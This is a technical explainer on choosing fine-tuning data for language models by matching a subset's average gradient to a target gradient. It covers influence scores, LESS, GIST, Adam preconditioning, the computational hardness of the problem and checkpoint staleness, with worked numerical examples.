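# Choosing fine-tuning data by gradient matching: subsets whose average gradient approximates a target gradient

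## Fine-tuning data, target examples and gradients

Gradient matching is a method of choosing training data for a language model. It applies when a developer wants the model to do better at a particular task and has only a few examples of that task, but also has a very large collection of other training examples, some useful for the task and many not. The method picks a fixed number of examples from the collection so that a training step on them changes the model in nearly the same way as a training step on the task examples would. It compares the two changes using the gradient, the quantity that determines how a model changes at each training step.

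### Loss, gradient and learning rate

A language model's parameters are its adjustable values, often billions of them, which together form a vector θ. A developer first trains the model on general text and then *fine-tunes* it by training it further on a much smaller set of examples, typically pairs of an instruction and a good response. The *loss* on such an example measures how badly the model predicts the response. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to that response, so a more probable response has a lower loss.

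The *gradient* of the loss is a vector with one entry per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that one parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed put. The gradient as a whole points in the direction of steepest increase, and training goes the other way. After one gradient step, the new parameters are

θ' = θ − η g

where g is the gradient and η, the *learning rate*, is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. A real training run repeats this many times, each time with the average gradient of a small batch of examples. It also has to recompute the gradient at every step, because the gradient at the new parameters differs from the gradient at the old ones. Most fine-tuning uses an optimiser such as Adam, which rescales the entries of the gradient before the step, but the plain version is enough for the basic argument.

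### A large pool and a few target examples

Good examples of a specialised task tend to be expensive. *SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) cites medicine, where a few cases validated by clinicians may define the task, and law, where a few examples annotated by experts may define it. Both fields also have far larger collections of cheap, noisy text that is only partly relevant.

The large collection is the *candidate pool*, the few good examples are the *target set*, and the number of pool examples to select is the *budget*, k. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) set up a version of the problem that several later papers reuse. Its candidate pool held about 270,000 instructions and responses from several public collections, and none obviously resembled the target tasks. The target set for MMLU, a multiple-choice test, had 285 examples, five for each of its 57 subjects. The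 set for BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, had 69, and the set for TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, had nine, one per language. The budget was 5 per cent of the pool, or roughly 13,500 examples. *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning* (Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues, 2026) cut the budget to 0.5 per cent, or roughly 1,350 examples.

Selecting a subset of the pool is a compromise between fine-tuning on the target set alone and fine-tuning on the whole pool. *Dr. Post-Training* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the choice between those two as one between noise and bias: the target examples represent the right task but are too few to give a stable signal, while the pool gives a stable signal for a task that is partly the wrong one. Here the target set has only nine examples, which is very little data for changing a model with billions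 of parameters.

Ideally, the developer would choose the k pool examples that, after training, give the model the lowest expected loss on the target task. Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) define the problem this way in *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* and note that optimising it directly is impractical. It would take a training run for every possible subset, and a pool of only 100 examples has about 17 trillion subsets of size ten. Using gradients, the developer can predict what training on an example would do with little compute and no training run.

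### What one example does to the target loss

Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on pool example i (the *example gradient*), let L* be the expected loss on the target task, and let g* be the gradient of L* (the *target gradient*). The target gradient cannot be computed exactly because the target set is only a small sample of the task. The usual estimate, ĝ, is the average gradient over the target set.

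Now take one gradient step on example i alone. The effect on the target loss follows in two lines, which Zhang, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *LESSER*, set out for a single target example:

θ' = θ − η g_i

L*(θ') − L*(θ) ≈ ⟨g*, θ' − θ⟩ = −η ⟨g_i, g*⟩

The first line is the gradient step. The second is a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as linear over the short distance from θ to θ'. The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors. The target loss therefore changes by about minus the learning rate times the inner product of the example gradient and the target gradient. The neglected terms are of order η², so the estimate is accurate only for small steps.

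Suppose a model has only two parameters, the target gradient is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.01. An example with gradient (2, 0.1) has an inner product of 2.1 with the target gradient, so a step on it lowers the target loss by about 0.021. An example with gradient (1, −1) has an inner product of zero, so to first order a step on it leaves the target loss unchanged, because the change in one parameter lowers the loss as much as the change in the other raises it. An example with gradient (−2, 1) has an inner product of −1, so a step on it raises the target loss by about 0.01, though the example may still be useful for a different target.

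The same holds with billions of parameters. If the inner product is positive, a small step on the example also lowers the target loss. If it is zero, the two gradients are perpendicular, and if it is negative, the step raises the target loss. Doubling the length of an example's gradient doubles its inner product with any other vector, so many methods divide by the lengths of both vectors to get the cosine of the angle between them. An example's *alignment score* is either the inner product or the cosine, computed against the estimate ĝ.

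The approximation works well where researchers have checked it over single training steps. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, trained a network of 240,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps for 100 test images. The correlation was 0.978. In 2024 Wang, Wu and colleagues, in *GREATS*, ran a similar check on the language model GPT-2. They drew different subsets of a batch at the 3,500th training step and compared the actual drop in loss on a held-out example with the sum of the first-order estimates for the examples in each subset. The two correlated, and the correlation improved substantially when they added a second-order term for the interaction between examples in the same step, which the sum of single-example estimates leaves out.

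### TracIn: from one step to a training run

Fine-tuning takes many steps, and an inner product at the starting parameters describes only the first. Pruthi and colleagues extended the estimate to a whole run with TracIn. Ideally, the influence of a training example on a test example is defined as the total drop in the test example's loss over all the steps that used the training example. If each step uses one example, the influences of all the training examples add up to exactly the drop in the test loss between the start and end of training. Training examples with positive influence are *proponents* of the test example, and those with negative influence are *opponents*.

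Measuring the drops directly would require knowing the test example during training and evaluating its loss at every step. So Pruthi and colleagues replace each drop with the first-order estimate, η times the inner product, and evaluate it only at a few *checkpoints*, copies of the parameters that developers commonly save during training. For training example i and test example j, the practical formula is

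influence of i on j ≈ Σ_c η_c ⟨g_i(θ_c), g_j(θ_c)⟩

with the sum running over the checkpoints c, and with η_c as the learning rate in the stretch of training that ends at checkpoint c. The formula assumes that training visits each example once between checkpoints.

Older influence functions estimate how the test loss would change if one dropped a training example and retrained the model. When the data contain near copies of an example, dropping one of them changes the loss by almost nothing, even if the copies together have a large effect. TracIn instead scores each copy by the effect of its own training steps on the test loss.

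Pruthi and colleagues built TracIn to inspect data that a model had already seen. In one test they gave wrong labels to 10 per cent of the images in a standard dataset, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80 per cent of the mislabelled images. The formula also works for an example i that was not used in training. Pruthi and colleagues remark that the sum then approximates the influence the example would have had if training had visited it at each checkpoint. The formula can therefore be used to select examples on which the model has not yet trained, as Xia and colleagues did for language models.

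### Three aims that are easy to confuse

Several families of methods compare gradients to choose data, and they want different things from the comparison.

One aim is to approximate the gradient of the whole training set. In *Coresets for Data-efficient Training of Machine Learning Models*, Mirzasoleiman, Bilmes and Leskovec (2019) look for a *coreset*, a small weighted subset of the data, whose weighted gradients add up to nearly the full gradient. The goal is to train faster without losing performance relative to the full data. Their method, CRAIG, made training up to six times faster for logistic regression and three times faster for neural networks, at practically the same loss and accuracy. Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set*, observe that a subset which reproduced a batch's gradient exactly would produce the same update as the full batch. When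 they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 64 examples out of every 128, four methods of this kind averaged between 53.4 and 54.2 per cent on four benchmarks, compared with 54.2 for the full batch and 52.6 for a random half. The survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025) likewise treats any gain in generalisation from such methods as indirect. When only part of the pool is relevant, matching its full gradient is undesirable because the subset would also reproduce the influence of the irrelevant examples.

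Unlike gradient matching, influence scoring rates each example without considering what else goes into the subset. The developer scores each pool example against the direction given by the target set, using a measure such as its alignment score or TracIn sum, and keeps the highest-scoring examples. Zhao and colleagues argue that ignoring the rest of the subset does the most harm when the subset is small, because near-duplicates fill the top of the ranking and take up the few available places.

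Gradient matching here mainly means choosing k pool examples whose *average* gradient is as close as possible to the estimated target gradient ĝ. In the earlier two-parameter model with target gradient (1, 1), the pool might contain two near-identical examples with gradient (2, 0.1) and a third with gradient (0, 1.9). Their scores are 2.1, 2.1 and 1.9. With a budget of two, ranking by score selects the near-duplicates, whose average, (2, 0.1), moves the first parameter twice as far as the target gradient does and hardly moves the second. Selecting one of the duplicates and the lower-scoring third example instead gives an average of (1, 1), which equals the target gradient.

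Methods with different aims can use the same algorithm. *GRAD-MATCH* (Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) uses one procedure to match the gradient of either the training set or a separate validation set, so changing the input turns a coreset method into a target-matching one. Hu and colleagues treat ranking by alignment score as a low-compute approximation to the full matching problem. Nayak and colleagues interpret many selection rules, including some that use no gradients, as approximate ways of reducing the distance between the chosen subset and the target set.

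### From CRAIG to the methods of 2026

This line of work began with efficient training in general. CRAIG appeared at ICML in 2020, the same year TracIn provided the influence score, and GRAD-MATCH followed in 2021. In 2024, LESS extended gradient-based selection to the instruction tuning of language models. It computes gradients with *LoRA* (2021), which leaves a model's original weights fixed and trains small low-rank matrices added to them. For the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2-7B, this reduces the gradient to under 2 per cent of the model's size. LESS selects *offline*, choosing the subset once before the final training begins. GREATS, also from 2024, selects *online*, choosing from a fresh batch at every training step. *ClusterUCB* (2025) describes an intermediate schedule that recomputes the scores and updates the subset after each period of training.

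Much of the work since then tries to fix individual weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues reduce computation by using only the gradient of the model's output layer, which requires no backpropagation through the rest of the network. Zhao and colleagues subtract a penalty for similarity between the chosen examples. Hu and colleagues train different parts of the model on different subsets. Chen and colleagues, who select data online and without a target set, compare each example with an average that excludes it. In November 2026, Jung and colleagues added a limit on how far the selected data may shift the model's behaviour outside the target task.

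## The matching problem and why it is hard to solve exactly

Let S be a subset of k examples from the candidate pool, and let g_S be the average of their gradients:

g_S = (1/k) Σ_{i∈S} g_i

The matching problem is to find, among all subsets of size k, the one that minimises

‖g_S − ĝ‖²

This squared distance between the subset's average gradient and the estimated target gradient is the *matching error*.

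### From the target loss to a distance

The first-order estimate of the target loss has an obvious defect: the longer the step, the larger the predicted improvement, without limit. Real losses curve, and a step that is too long overshoots. Hu and colleagues obtain the matching problem by limiting how sharply the loss can curve. They assume that the target loss L* is *β-smooth*, which means that moving the parameters by a distance r changes the gradient of L* by at most βr. For any update direction u and learning rate η, it follows that

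L*(θ − ηu) ≤ L*(θ) − η⟨g*, u⟩ + (βη²/2) ‖u‖²

The first two terms on the right are the first-order estimate. The third term is the most that curvature can add to the loss. It grows with the square of the length of u, while the predicted decrease in loss grows only in proportion to the length, so beyond some point a longer update makes the bound worse.

The developer now looks for the direction u that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The target gradient g* is unknown, so ĝ takes its place. L*(θ) does not depend on u and drops out. After dividing by η, what remains is to maximise

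⟨ĝ, u⟩ − (βη/2) ‖u‖²

Completing the square turns this into

−(βη/2) ‖u − ĝ/(βη)‖² + ‖ĝ‖²/(2βη)

The second term is again the same for every u. The best available u is therefore the one closest to ĝ/(βη), a vector that points the same way as ĝ but may have a different length. The two vectors are equal only when η = 1/β. Hu and colleagues adopt that learning rate, which reduces the problem to minimising ‖u − ĝ‖².

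The solution depends on which directions u is allowed to take. If u can be any direction, the solution is u = ĝ, which amounts to training on the target examples alone. If u can only be the average gradient of all the candidates, the solution is ordinary training on the pool. Data selection lies between these cases, since u must be the average gradient of some k candidates. Hu and colleagues apply this to a fresh batch of candidates at every training step, but the algebra is the same for a whole pool.

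### Alignment and redundancy

Multiplying out the matching error gives

‖g_S − ĝ‖² = ‖g_S‖² − 2⟨g_S, ĝ⟩ + ‖ĝ‖²

The last term is the same for every subset. Written out over the selected examples, the other two are

2⟨g_S, ĝ⟩ = (2/k) Σ_{i∈S} ⟨g_i, ĝ⟩

‖g_S‖² = (1/k²) Σ_{i∈S} Σ_{j∈S} ⟨g_i, g_j⟩

The first of these, the *alignment term*, is a sum of separate alignment scores, so an example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the subset. The second, the *redundancy penalty*, has a term for every pair of selected examples. A pair raises the penalty if its gradients point in similar directions, lowers it if they point in opposite directions, and has no effect if they are perpendicular.

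The double sum also pairs each example with itself, which adds the squared length of its gradient, so the penalty is larger for long gradients as well as for similar ones. With a budget of two examples, two of the four terms are squared lengths. With a budget of 13,500, as in LESS, there are 13,500 squared lengths and about 182 million cross terms. At that budget, if the gradients are equally long, an average cosine of 0.0001 between different gradients is enough for the cross terms to add up to more than the squared lengths.

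Both terms contain only inner products, so a developer who has the alignment scores and the *Gram matrix* (the table of inner products between all pairs of candidates) can compute the matching error of any subset, up to the constant ‖ĝ‖², without using the gradients again. Chen and colleagues write their selection objective in this form.

### An example with five candidates

Suppose again that the model has two parameters and that the estimated target gradient ĝ is (1, 1). The pool has five examples, with gradients

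A = (3, 0), B = (2.5, 0), C = (0, 2), D = (1, 0.5), E = (−1, −2)

and the budget is k = 2. The alignment scores are 3 for A, 2.5 for B, 2 for C, 1.5 for D and −3 for E. With only ten pairs, one can check them all. The matching error in the last column is the redundancy penalty minus the alignment term plus ‖ĝ‖², which is 2.

| Pair | Average gradient | Alignment term | Redundancy penalty | Matching error |
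|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | (2.75, 0) | 5.5 | 7.5625 | 4.0625 |
| A, C | (1.5, 1) | 5 | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| A, D | (2, 0.25) | 4.5 | 4.0625 | 1.5625 |
| A, E | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B, C | (1.25, 1) | 4.5 | 2.5625 | 0.0625 |
| B, D | (1.75, 0.25) | 4 | 3.125 | 1.125 |
| B, E | (0.75, −1) | −0.5 | 1.5625 | 4.0625 |
| C, D | (0.5, 1.25) | 3.5 | 1.8125 | 0.3125 |
| C, E | (−0.5, 0) | −1 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
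| D, E | (0, −0.75) | −1.5 | 0.5625 | 4.0625 |

The exact solution is {B, C}, with a matching error of 0.0625. Its average gradient overshoots the target by 0.25 in the first parameter and equals it in the second.

Neither term alone is enough to find this pair. {A, B} has the highest alignment term of all ten pairs, but its matching error ties for the worst because both gradients move the first parameter much too far and don't change the second. {C, E} has the lowest redundancy penalty because its two gradients nearly cancel, but their average points away from the target.

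The average of all five gradients is (1.1, 0.1), with a matching error of 0.82. Three pairs have smaller errors, namely {B, C}, {A, C} and {C, D}. A pair drawn at random has an expected error of 2.275, so a small subset matches the target better than the whole pool only if the developer chooses it well.

### How the learning rate changes the answer

These figures assume a learning rate of η = 1/β. At half that rate, the vector to match is ĝ/(βη) = (2, 2). The squared distance to this point is 1.5625 from {B, C} and 1.25 from {A, C}, so {A, C} becomes the best pair. At a tenth of 1/β, the vector is (10, 10) and the best pair is {A, B}, which tied for worst in the table. Its squared distance is 152.5625, compared with 153.25 for {A, C}.

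The bound multiplies the redundancy penalty by βη, since curvature has less effect over a shorter step. When the learning rate is small enough, overlap between the selected gradients adds little to the bound, and the subset with the highest alignment scores minimises it. The first-order argument for ranking by score is therefore the short-step case of the argument for matching.

Agrawal, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Minibatch Selection for Language Models via Partition Matroid Constrained Gradient Matching*, reach a similar trade-off without a smoothness bound. They start from the drop in loss on a validation example after one gradient step and ask how much a further training example i would add to that drop if the examples in S were already part of the step. Following the derivation in GREATS, they obtain approximately

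η⟨g_i, g_val⟩ − η²⟨g_i, H Σ_{j∈S} g_j⟩

Here g_val is the gradient on the validation example and H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of its loss. GREATS adds the selected gradients together instead of averaging them, which makes its step k times as long at the same learning rate. The overlap between examples again carries one more factor of η than the alignment does. The smoothness bound treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, but the Hessian accounts for the differences, so overlap only in directions where the loss is nearly flat does almost no harm. Products with the Hessian take a lot of computation, so GREATS replaces it with the identity matrix, which leaves plain inner products multiplied by η.

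In *Filter-then-Weight*, Wang, Baghershahi and colleagues (2026) compare this second-order estimate, also with the identity in place of the Hessian, with the matching error that they minimise. Relative to the alignment term, the squared length of the update has a weight of η/2 in the estimate and 1/2 in the matching error. Fine-tuning uses a small η, and at a learning rate of around 10⁻⁴, matching makes the penalty on length about ten thousand times as strong. They defend the heavier penalty as regularisation, because it discourages large combined gradients that fit the noise in a target gradient estimated from few examples. That may be a good reason to use it, but it is different from the reason for penalising length that follows from the loss estimate.

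The choice η = 1/β has a similar status in the derivation by Hu and colleagues. It removes the scale factor, but β is a fixed property of the target loss, while the learning rate η in their question-answering experiments rises during a short warm-up and then falls steadily, so it could equal 1/β only momentarily. Those runs also use AdamW, a variant of Adam, whereas the derivation assumes a plain gradient step. In the same experiments, the greedy rule of GREATS selected nearly the same examples as ranking by score alone. Its redundancy penalty is multiplied by the small factor η, which would have this effect. The developer therefore partly decides how strongly to penalise redundancy, and the plain matching error corresponds to one choice of that strength.

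### Searching over subsets

The number of subsets of size k in a pool of n examples is n!/(k!(n − k)!). When Hu and colleagues fine-tune on four examples out of every eight, there are only 70 subsets per step, and a computer can try them all. Chen and colleagues keep 64 examples out of 128, which gives about 2.4 × 10³⁷ subsets, and checking them at a billion per second would take more than 10²⁰ years. A pool of 100,000 examples has about 2.8 × 10⁴³ subsets of ten examples, and the number of subsets of 5,000 examples, or 5 per cent of the pool, has 8,620 digits.

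A large number of possible subsets does not by itself make the problem hard. If only alignment mattered, sorting the examples by alignment score and taking the top k would find the best subset in a fraction of a second. Sorting works because the alignment term is a sum of separate contributions, so exchanging one example for another changes it in proportion to the difference between their scores, whatever the other k − 1 examples are. With the redundancy penalty, the value of an example depends on which others are chosen. In the five-candidate example, B is a better partner than A for C but a worse one for E, so no single ranking of A and B is right for both.

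The exact solution also cannot be built up from smaller solutions. With a budget of one example, the best choice is D, whose gradient has a matching error of 0.25. But D is not in the best pair, so keeping D and adding a second example cannot give the exact solution for two.

In *Towards Faithful Data Selection*, Inane, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) prove that finding the subset of a given size whose average gradient best matches that of the whole pool is *NP-hard*. This means that no algorithm can solve every instance in time that grows at most polynomially with its size, unless P = NP. The result holds even when the model has a single parameter. Their proof uses the subset-sum problem with a fixed number of terms, which is to decide whether some k numbers in a list add up to a given total. The same connection holds for a separate target gradient ĝ. With one parameter, every gradient is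 a single number, and k of them average exactly to ĝ only if they add up to kĝ. A method that always found the smallest matching error would therefore solve every such subset-sum problem, because that error is zero only when k numbers with the required total exist.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and real gradients may be easier to match. On batches small enough for an exhaustive search, Chen and colleagues found that a greedy method reached 99.99 per cent of the best possible value on average and never less than 99.6 per cent. However, their version lets the selected examples have unequal weights, and results on such small batches are weak evidence about a pool of 100,000. Greedy methods have a general guarantee when the objective is *submodular*, meaning that an example adds at least as much to a small subset as to any larger subset that contains it. Neither the objective of Inane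 and colleagues nor that of GREATS is submodular. Agrawal and colleagues add that the GREATS objective can decrease when an example joins the subset, for instance if its gradient is nearly perpendicular to the target but closely resembles those already chosen.

The Gram matrix is also an obstacle for a large pool. With 100,000 candidates, it has ten billion entries, about five billion of them distinct, and each is the inner product of two vectors that may have millions of entries. Practical methods therefore drop the penalty, build the subset one example at a time, or replace the yes-or-no choice with continuous weights. Hu and colleagues note that using continuous weights removes the search over subsets.

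### Exact solutions and the best training data

An exact solution for the estimate ĝ can match the true target gradient worse than other subsets do. If the true gradient in the example were (0.7, 1.2) instead of (1, 1), its squared distance from {B, C}, the exact solution for ĝ, would be 0.3425, but only 0.0425 from {C, D}, the third-best pair in the table.

Inane and colleagues show that a small validation set can limit even a selector with unlimited computing power. They consider a training set of n examples and a validation set of v examples from the same distribution, and a selector that may keep a fixed fraction of the training set, below one third. They construct classification problems in which some subset of that size would always train an accurate model. Yet for every selector and every learning algorithm, at least one of these problems forces an average error of at least a constant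 times n/(n + v). The error can approach zero only if the validation set becomes much larger than the training set, whereas in targeted fine-tuning the target set is far smaller than the pool. The theorem rules out a guarantee, for all data, that a selector with a small validation set will find the best subset. It does not predict how selection will do on ordinary data, because the constant is very small and the problems are designed to hide which examples will matter at test time.

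## Which gradients are compared, and when

Before solving the matching problem, the developer has to decide which gradient to compute for each candidate and for the target. The gradient can cover all the model's parameters or only a small added set, and it can come from the model before fine-tuning or from a later checkpoint. The developer can also normalise the gradient to unit length or replace it with the step the optimiser would take. A subset that matches the target closely under one of these choices can match it badly under another.

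### How LESS represents an example

Many later methods build on LESS or are compared with it. Xia and colleagues first do a warm-up run, fine-tuning the base model with LoRA on a random 5 per cent of the pool for four *epochs*, or passes through the data, and saving a checkpoint after each. For TracIn, the relevant checkpoints would come from training on the selected subset, but that subset has not been selected yet, so LESS uses the warm-up checkpoints instead.

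At each checkpoint, they compute the gradient of every pool example with respect to the LoRA matrices, which have 135 million entries for Llama-2-7B. They then convert it into the update that Adam would make. Adam keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for past gradients and v for their squares. If the next step uses example i, then, entry by entry,

m_i = β₁ m + (1 − β₁) g_i

v_i = β₂ v + (1 − β₂) g_i²

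Γ_i = m_i / (√v_i + ε)

and the parameters change by −η Γ_i. The constants β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages move, and ε prevents division by zero. (Adam also corrects both averages for having started at zero.) The warm-up run supplies m and v.

Xia and colleagues use the plain gradient for the target examples. In the first-order estimate, the slope of the target loss is a plain gradient under any optimiser, and only the change in the parameters depends on the optimiser, because it is the step the optimiser takes on the candidate.

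The target examples fall into subtasks, such as the nine languages of TyDiQA, and LESS averages the gradients within each one. After a random projection that shortens every vector to 8,192 numbers, the score of example i for subtask j is

score(i, j) = Σ_c η_c cos(ĝ_j(θ_c), Γ_i(θ_c))

where ĝ_j is the average gradient of subtask j and η_c is the average learning rate during epoch c. Using the average rate prevents an example from scoring highly merely because the shuffled order placed it early in an epoch, when the rate was higher. LESS keeps the examples with the highest score on any one subtask.

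The warm-up mattered a great deal. With four checkpoints from the default warm-up, the trained Llama-2-7B averaged 49.3 on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, compared with 46.0 for random selection. With gradients from the original model and no warm-up, it averaged 46.2, but that test also had to use plain gradients because Adam's running averages from pre-training were not available, so it changed two things at once. A warm-up on the whole pool gave an average of 50.5, and a single checkpoint from the default warm-up gave 47.8.

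### Response length and the cosine

TracIn compares gradients by their inner products, but LESS uses cosines because inner products are biased towards examples with short responses. The loss on an example is the average loss over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of its response, so its gradient is an average of token gradients. These point in partly different directions and partly cancel, so the average tends to be shorter when there are more tokens. Xia and colleagues found that longer responses tended to have shorter gradients in all their data, both for plain gradients and for Adam's updates.

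They consider a simple model in which each token gradient is a vector μ shared by the whole response plus independent noise. If the noise has an expected squared length of σ², the average over T tokens has an expected squared length of

‖μ‖² + σ²/T

With ‖μ‖² = 1 and σ² = 99, this comes to 100 for a one-token response and 2 for a 99-token response. The expected inner product with the target is the same for both lengths, but the noise spreads the scores of one-token responses about ten times as widely. Short responses therefore dominate both ends of the ranking, and a rule that keeps the top few per cent selects mostly short responses. Xia and colleagues doubt that the noise is independent, because tokens in a text depend on one another, but the model reproduces the trend they observed.

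They measured the effect by selecting data for Llama-2-7B with each kind of score. The table gives the resulting test scores, with the average response length of the selected data in brackets.

| Test | Random selection | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 46.5 (105 tokens) | 47.3 (11 tokens) | 50.2 (15 tokens) |
| TyDiQA | 52.7 (105 tokens) | 52.3 (20 tokens) | 56.2 (44 tokens) |
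| BBH | 38.9 (105 tokens) | 37.4 (19 tokens) | 41.5 (101 tokens) |

Selection by inner product did slightly worse than random selection on two of the three tests. Selection by cosine similarity gives much longer responses for TyDiQA and BBH. It still gives very short ones for MMLU, but MMLU answers are single letters, so short responses may be the relevant ones.

Xia and colleagues take the bias as a sign that one should select individual tokens, not as an error in the first-order estimate. They reason that some token gradients in a response help the target and others don't. Selecting tokens would require a separate gradient for each one, which they consider infeasible for large models.

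The cosine has a disadvantage for matching because it discards gradient length, while a training step averages gradients at their actual lengths. In the five-candidate example, A = (3, 0) and B = (2.5, 0) both become (1, 0) after normalisation. The pair whose normalised gradients average closest to the normalised target is {C, D}. The actual matching error of {C, D} is 0.3125, five times the error of the exact solution, {B, C}.

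A method that minimises the matching error therefore needs the original lengths and must handle the length bias in some other way. The redundancy penalty helps little, because in a subset of thousands of examples the squared lengths are usually a tiny fraction of the penalty.

### Matching the step that Adam takes

Adam divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical recent size. Because of this rescaling, called the *preconditioner*, two gradients that are close to each other can produce very different steps.

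Suppose in the five-candidate example that the first parameter has had large gradients and the second small ones, so Adam halves each gradient's first entry and doubles its second. The candidates' steps are then (1.5, 0) for A, (1.25, 0) for B, (0, 4) for C, (0.5, 1) for D and (−0.5, −4) for E. The pair whose average step is closest to the target gradient (1, 1) is now {A, D}, with a squared distance of 0.25. The squared distance for {B, C} rises from 0.0625 to about 1.14.

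Wang and colleagues put the optimiser into the matching objective for this reason. They minimise the distance between the target gradient and P(Σ w_i g_i), where P stands for Adam's operation on the combined gradient and w_i is the weight of example i. The difficulty is that v contains the square of the new gradient, so Adam's update for a sum of gradients is not the sum of its updates for each one. They avoid this by freezing the preconditioner at its value from the previous step, which is reasonable because v changes slowly. P then multiplies each entry by a fixed number. With D as the vector of these numbers and ⊙ for entry-by-entry multiplication,

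⟨ĝ, D ⊙ g_i⟩ = ⟨D ⊙ ĝ, g_i⟩

so the developer can rescale the target gradient once and leave the candidates' gradients as they are. The approximation leaves out the momentum m from earlier steps, which is part of the real update whichever examples the developer selects.

In LESS, correcting for Adam helped modestly. When Xia and colleagues ran the warm-up on the whole pool, scoring with Adam's updates gave an average of 50.5 on the three tests, and scoring with plain gradients gave 49.7, although plain gradients were slightly ahead on TyDiQA. Using only the sign of each gradient entry, which approximates Adam's behaviour early in training, gave 47.8. The standard deviation between repeated runs of LESS on this model was 0.5 to 0.7 on each test.

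A score that describes the optimiser's own step is not always the best one either. Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026), in *OptiSelect*, compared five optimisers in pre-training, using models of 124 million and 720 million parameters and selecting new data at every step. They prove that, if the scores follow a normal distribution, selection improves on a random batch by an amount proportional to the spread of the scores. Keeping the better half of the candidates gains about 0.8 standard deviations. The optimiser Lion keeps only the sign of a mixture of momentum and new gradient. When the momentum dominates, nearly every candidate produces the same signs, so the scores barely differ and selection gains little.

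Fan and colleagues also scored the data with one optimiser's rescaling while training the model with another. AdamW's rescaling gave the best scores even when training used Muon, an optimiser that transforms each weight matrix's update as a whole. The theorem does not by itself explain this, because it concerns scores that describe the step actually taken. The finding may not carry over to fine-tuning, but it weakens the assumption that describing the step more accurately always gives a better selection.

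### GIST and the coupling between LoRA parameters

*GIST* (Min, Huang and colleagues, 2026) raises a different objection to the Adam correction, based on the shape of the loss. Its ideal is the Newton step, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian. This replaces the inner product ⟨ĝ, g_i⟩ with the score ĝᵀ H⁻¹ g_i, where H is the Hessian of the target loss. Computing H is infeasible for a language model. *GIST* interprets Adam's rescaling as a diagonal substitute for H⁻¹, which treats every parameter as independent of the others.

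They argue that LoRA parameters are far from independent. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are the small trained matrices. Two entries in the same row of A change W through the same column of B. If the curvature of the loss links the corresponding entries of W, it also links the two entries of A. A diagonal matrix can stretch or shrink the axes but cannot represent such links. For two parameters with the Hessian

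| | |
|---|---|
| 1 | ρ |
| ρ | 1 |

every diagonal approximation has a squared error of at least 2ρ². Adam also enlarges the entries where gradients have been small, which Min and colleagues expect to amplify noise, since only a few directions in the LoRA parameters carry much information about the task.

LESS models the steps Adam takes, while GIST models the direction of a Newton step, which would be better but is never taken in training. If Adam trains the model, its diagonal rescaling is exactly what is applied to the gradient at the next step, however strongly the loss couples the parameters. The case for GIST therefore depends on whether the Newton direction predicts the result of a long run better than an accurate model of Adam's individual steps.

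GIST runs the warm-up for one epoch and uses plain LoRA gradients from that one checkpoint. It stacks the gradients of the target examples into a matrix and applies a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions in which these gradients vary most. It keeps enough directions to cover about 95 per cent of the variation: 150 for the 285 target examples of MMLU and all nine for TyDiQA. It then projects the candidates' gradients onto the subspace these directions span, and scores each candidate by the highest cosine between its projected gradient and that of any target example.

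When GIST keeps every direction, as it does for TyDiQA, the projection leaves the inner products unchanged because the target gradients already lie in the subspace. Only the denominator of the cosine changes, because it now excludes the part of the candidate's gradient outside the subspace. With a single target example, the subspace would be a line, and every candidate with a positive inner product would score exactly 1. A candidate can therefore score high even if its gradient lies almost entirely outside the subspace, and training on it still updates the model in those outside directions.

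Min and colleagues compared GIST and LESS on MMLU, TyDiQA and BBH, using three models. GIST did better in six of the nine comparisons. The average gain over the base model was 6.2 points with GIST and 5.9 with LESS for Llama-2-7B, 4.5 and 3.3 for Llama-3.2-3B, and 1.5 and 1.1 for Qwen2.5-1.5B.

Tests in the GIST paper suggest that much of the method's advantage over LESS comes from the choice of checkpoint. On Llama-3.2-3B, where the gap was largest, GIST averaged 57.8 with one checkpoint and 56.8 with four, while LESS averaged 56.6 with four. The number of directions had a small effect. On MMLU, accuracy was 62.1 per cent with ten directions, 62.9 with 150 and 62.5 with all 285.

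### Gradients that go out of date

Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, and the gradients change with them, so a subset that matches the target gradient at the start may no longer match it later. *ClusterUCB* cites an earlier finding that gradient-based scores soon stop being informative as training continues.

Min and colleagues measured how the age of a checkpoint affects data selection. They selected data for Llama-3.2-3B using the checkpoint from each of the four warm-up epochs, and then using progressively larger combinations of these checkpoints, and tested the trained models on TyDiQA.

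| Warm-up epoch | Accuracy using this epoch alone | Accuracy using all epochs up to this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.2 | 69.2 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 70.2 |
| 3 | 66.0 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 64.3 | 67.3 |

Random selection scored 64.1 in the same experiments, so by the fourth epoch the gradients were almost useless for selection. Min and colleagues attribute the decline to the target gradients, which concentrate in fewer directions as training continues. The result conflicts with LESS, where four checkpoints did better than one. The two experiments used the same pool but different models and scores, so it's unclear from them how many checkpoints a developer should use.

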